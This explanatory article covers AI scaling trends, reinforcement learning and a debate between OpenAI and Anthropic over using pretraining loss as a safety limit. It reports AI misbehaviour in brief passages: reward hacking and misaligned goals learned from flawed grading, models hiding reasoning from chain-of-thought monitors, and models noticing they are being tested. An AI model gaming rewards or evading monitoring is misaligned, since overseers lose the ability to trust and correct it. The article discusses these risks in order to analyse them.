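When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in February 2026, the capability indices did not speed up. A METR research note from December 5, described by Techkoll, offers a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to check their work or try another approach, and this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of tokens in different proportions over time.

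Suppose an index rose by 12 points in 2025, 10 of them from better use of output and 2 from lower loss. If lower loss contributed 9 points in 2026 and better use of output only 3, the index would still rise by 12, and the index alone would not show the change. The note's three METR researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If they are right, a forecaster needs both trends, because the index can rise steadily while the contribution of each changes.

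### Reinforcement learning and the source of its tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers instead of from existing text. The developer gives it a task whose result a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code with tests. The model makes several attempts, the program rewards the successful ones, and training adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. OpenAI's published losses are for the base models, so this later stage can't affect them.

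A one-time catch-up in reinforcement learning compute could explain some of the speedup. Suppose that pretraining compute triples every year, while reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of that amount and grows thirtyfold a year. After one year it is 10% of pretraining compute, and after two years the two are equal. It can't keep growing thirtyfold after that, because it would soon far exceed the developer's budget. Its growth has to slow towards that of total compute, and scores should then rise more slowly unless progress comes from another source. A forecast that extended the trend from the two catch-up years would overestimate progress.

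The tasks matter as much here as the text does in pretraining. On a fixed set of tasks, the gains must eventually level off, because a model can't succeed more than 100% of the time. To keep improving the model, a developer needs harder tasks and a reliable way to check each answer. Such checks are easy to write for mathematics and programming, but much harder when experts disagree about what a good answer is. Scores may therefore rise quickly in subjects with checkable answers and slowly elsewhere, even for the same base model. Epoch AI's explanation for WeirdML fits this, although one benchmark is weak evidence.

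Poorly designed tasks can also teach a model bad habits. If a grading program accepts wrong solutions that pass its tests, training rewards the model for finding them. Kaplan warns that flawed reward environments can directly lead agents to chase scores or develop misaligned goals, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家.

### Whether loss should be a shared yardstick

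Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on training limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to train past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

The main argument for loss is that it stays useful as models improve. Tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mostly too easy by the time of GPT-4, and GPT-2 would fail nearly all current tests, but every language model has a loss on any text. Loss can also reflect abilities that nobody has thought to test. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Compute is a weaker alternative, since Anthropic's disclosure shows that frontier models can come from much smaller training runs than outsiders had assumed.

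Loss may also be relevant to a risk that benchmarks don't measure. Kaplan concedes that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it in its chain of thought. This would make the model harder to monitor even if its benchmark scores stayed the same.

Kaplan argues against a limit on loss alone, because a limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Such a limit could also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic's larger recent models scored lower for misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, IT之家 reports. Kaplan cautions that models are increasingly aware of being tested, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

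A company could also game the measure. Developers try to lower their loss to look good, but a limit would give them a reason to keep it high. If the test text were code, a company could leave most code out of pretraining and teach programming afterwards, and the measured loss would understate what the finished model could do. Changing the test text regularly and measuring loss on several kinds of text would help.

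Microsoft's result shows that companies can compare losses when they share a test set and a tokenizer. Microsoft expects other companies will need to report bits per byte, because their tokenizers differ, and to use new test sets, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data was a special case.

OpenAI and Kaplan disagree more deeply about what reinforcement learning does. OpenAI describes it as a way to draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. If that is right, the base model sets a ceiling, and a limit on loss would eventually limit ability. Kaplan treats reinforcement learning as a major source of capability that loss doesn't measure. Capability rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 at nearly constant loss, so any ceiling was far above what GPT-4o could do, but this doesn't show whether a ceiling exists. Testing that would require adding reinforcement learning to a fixed base model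 until scores stopped rising. OpenAI's record doesn't include such a test, because by 2026 the loss of its new base models was falling again.

Instead of a single limit on loss, Kaplan proposes combining a capability score measured after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the results. A capability score captures gains that loss misses, but a company can measure it only after training the model, whereas a scaling law can predict the loss before pretraining begins.
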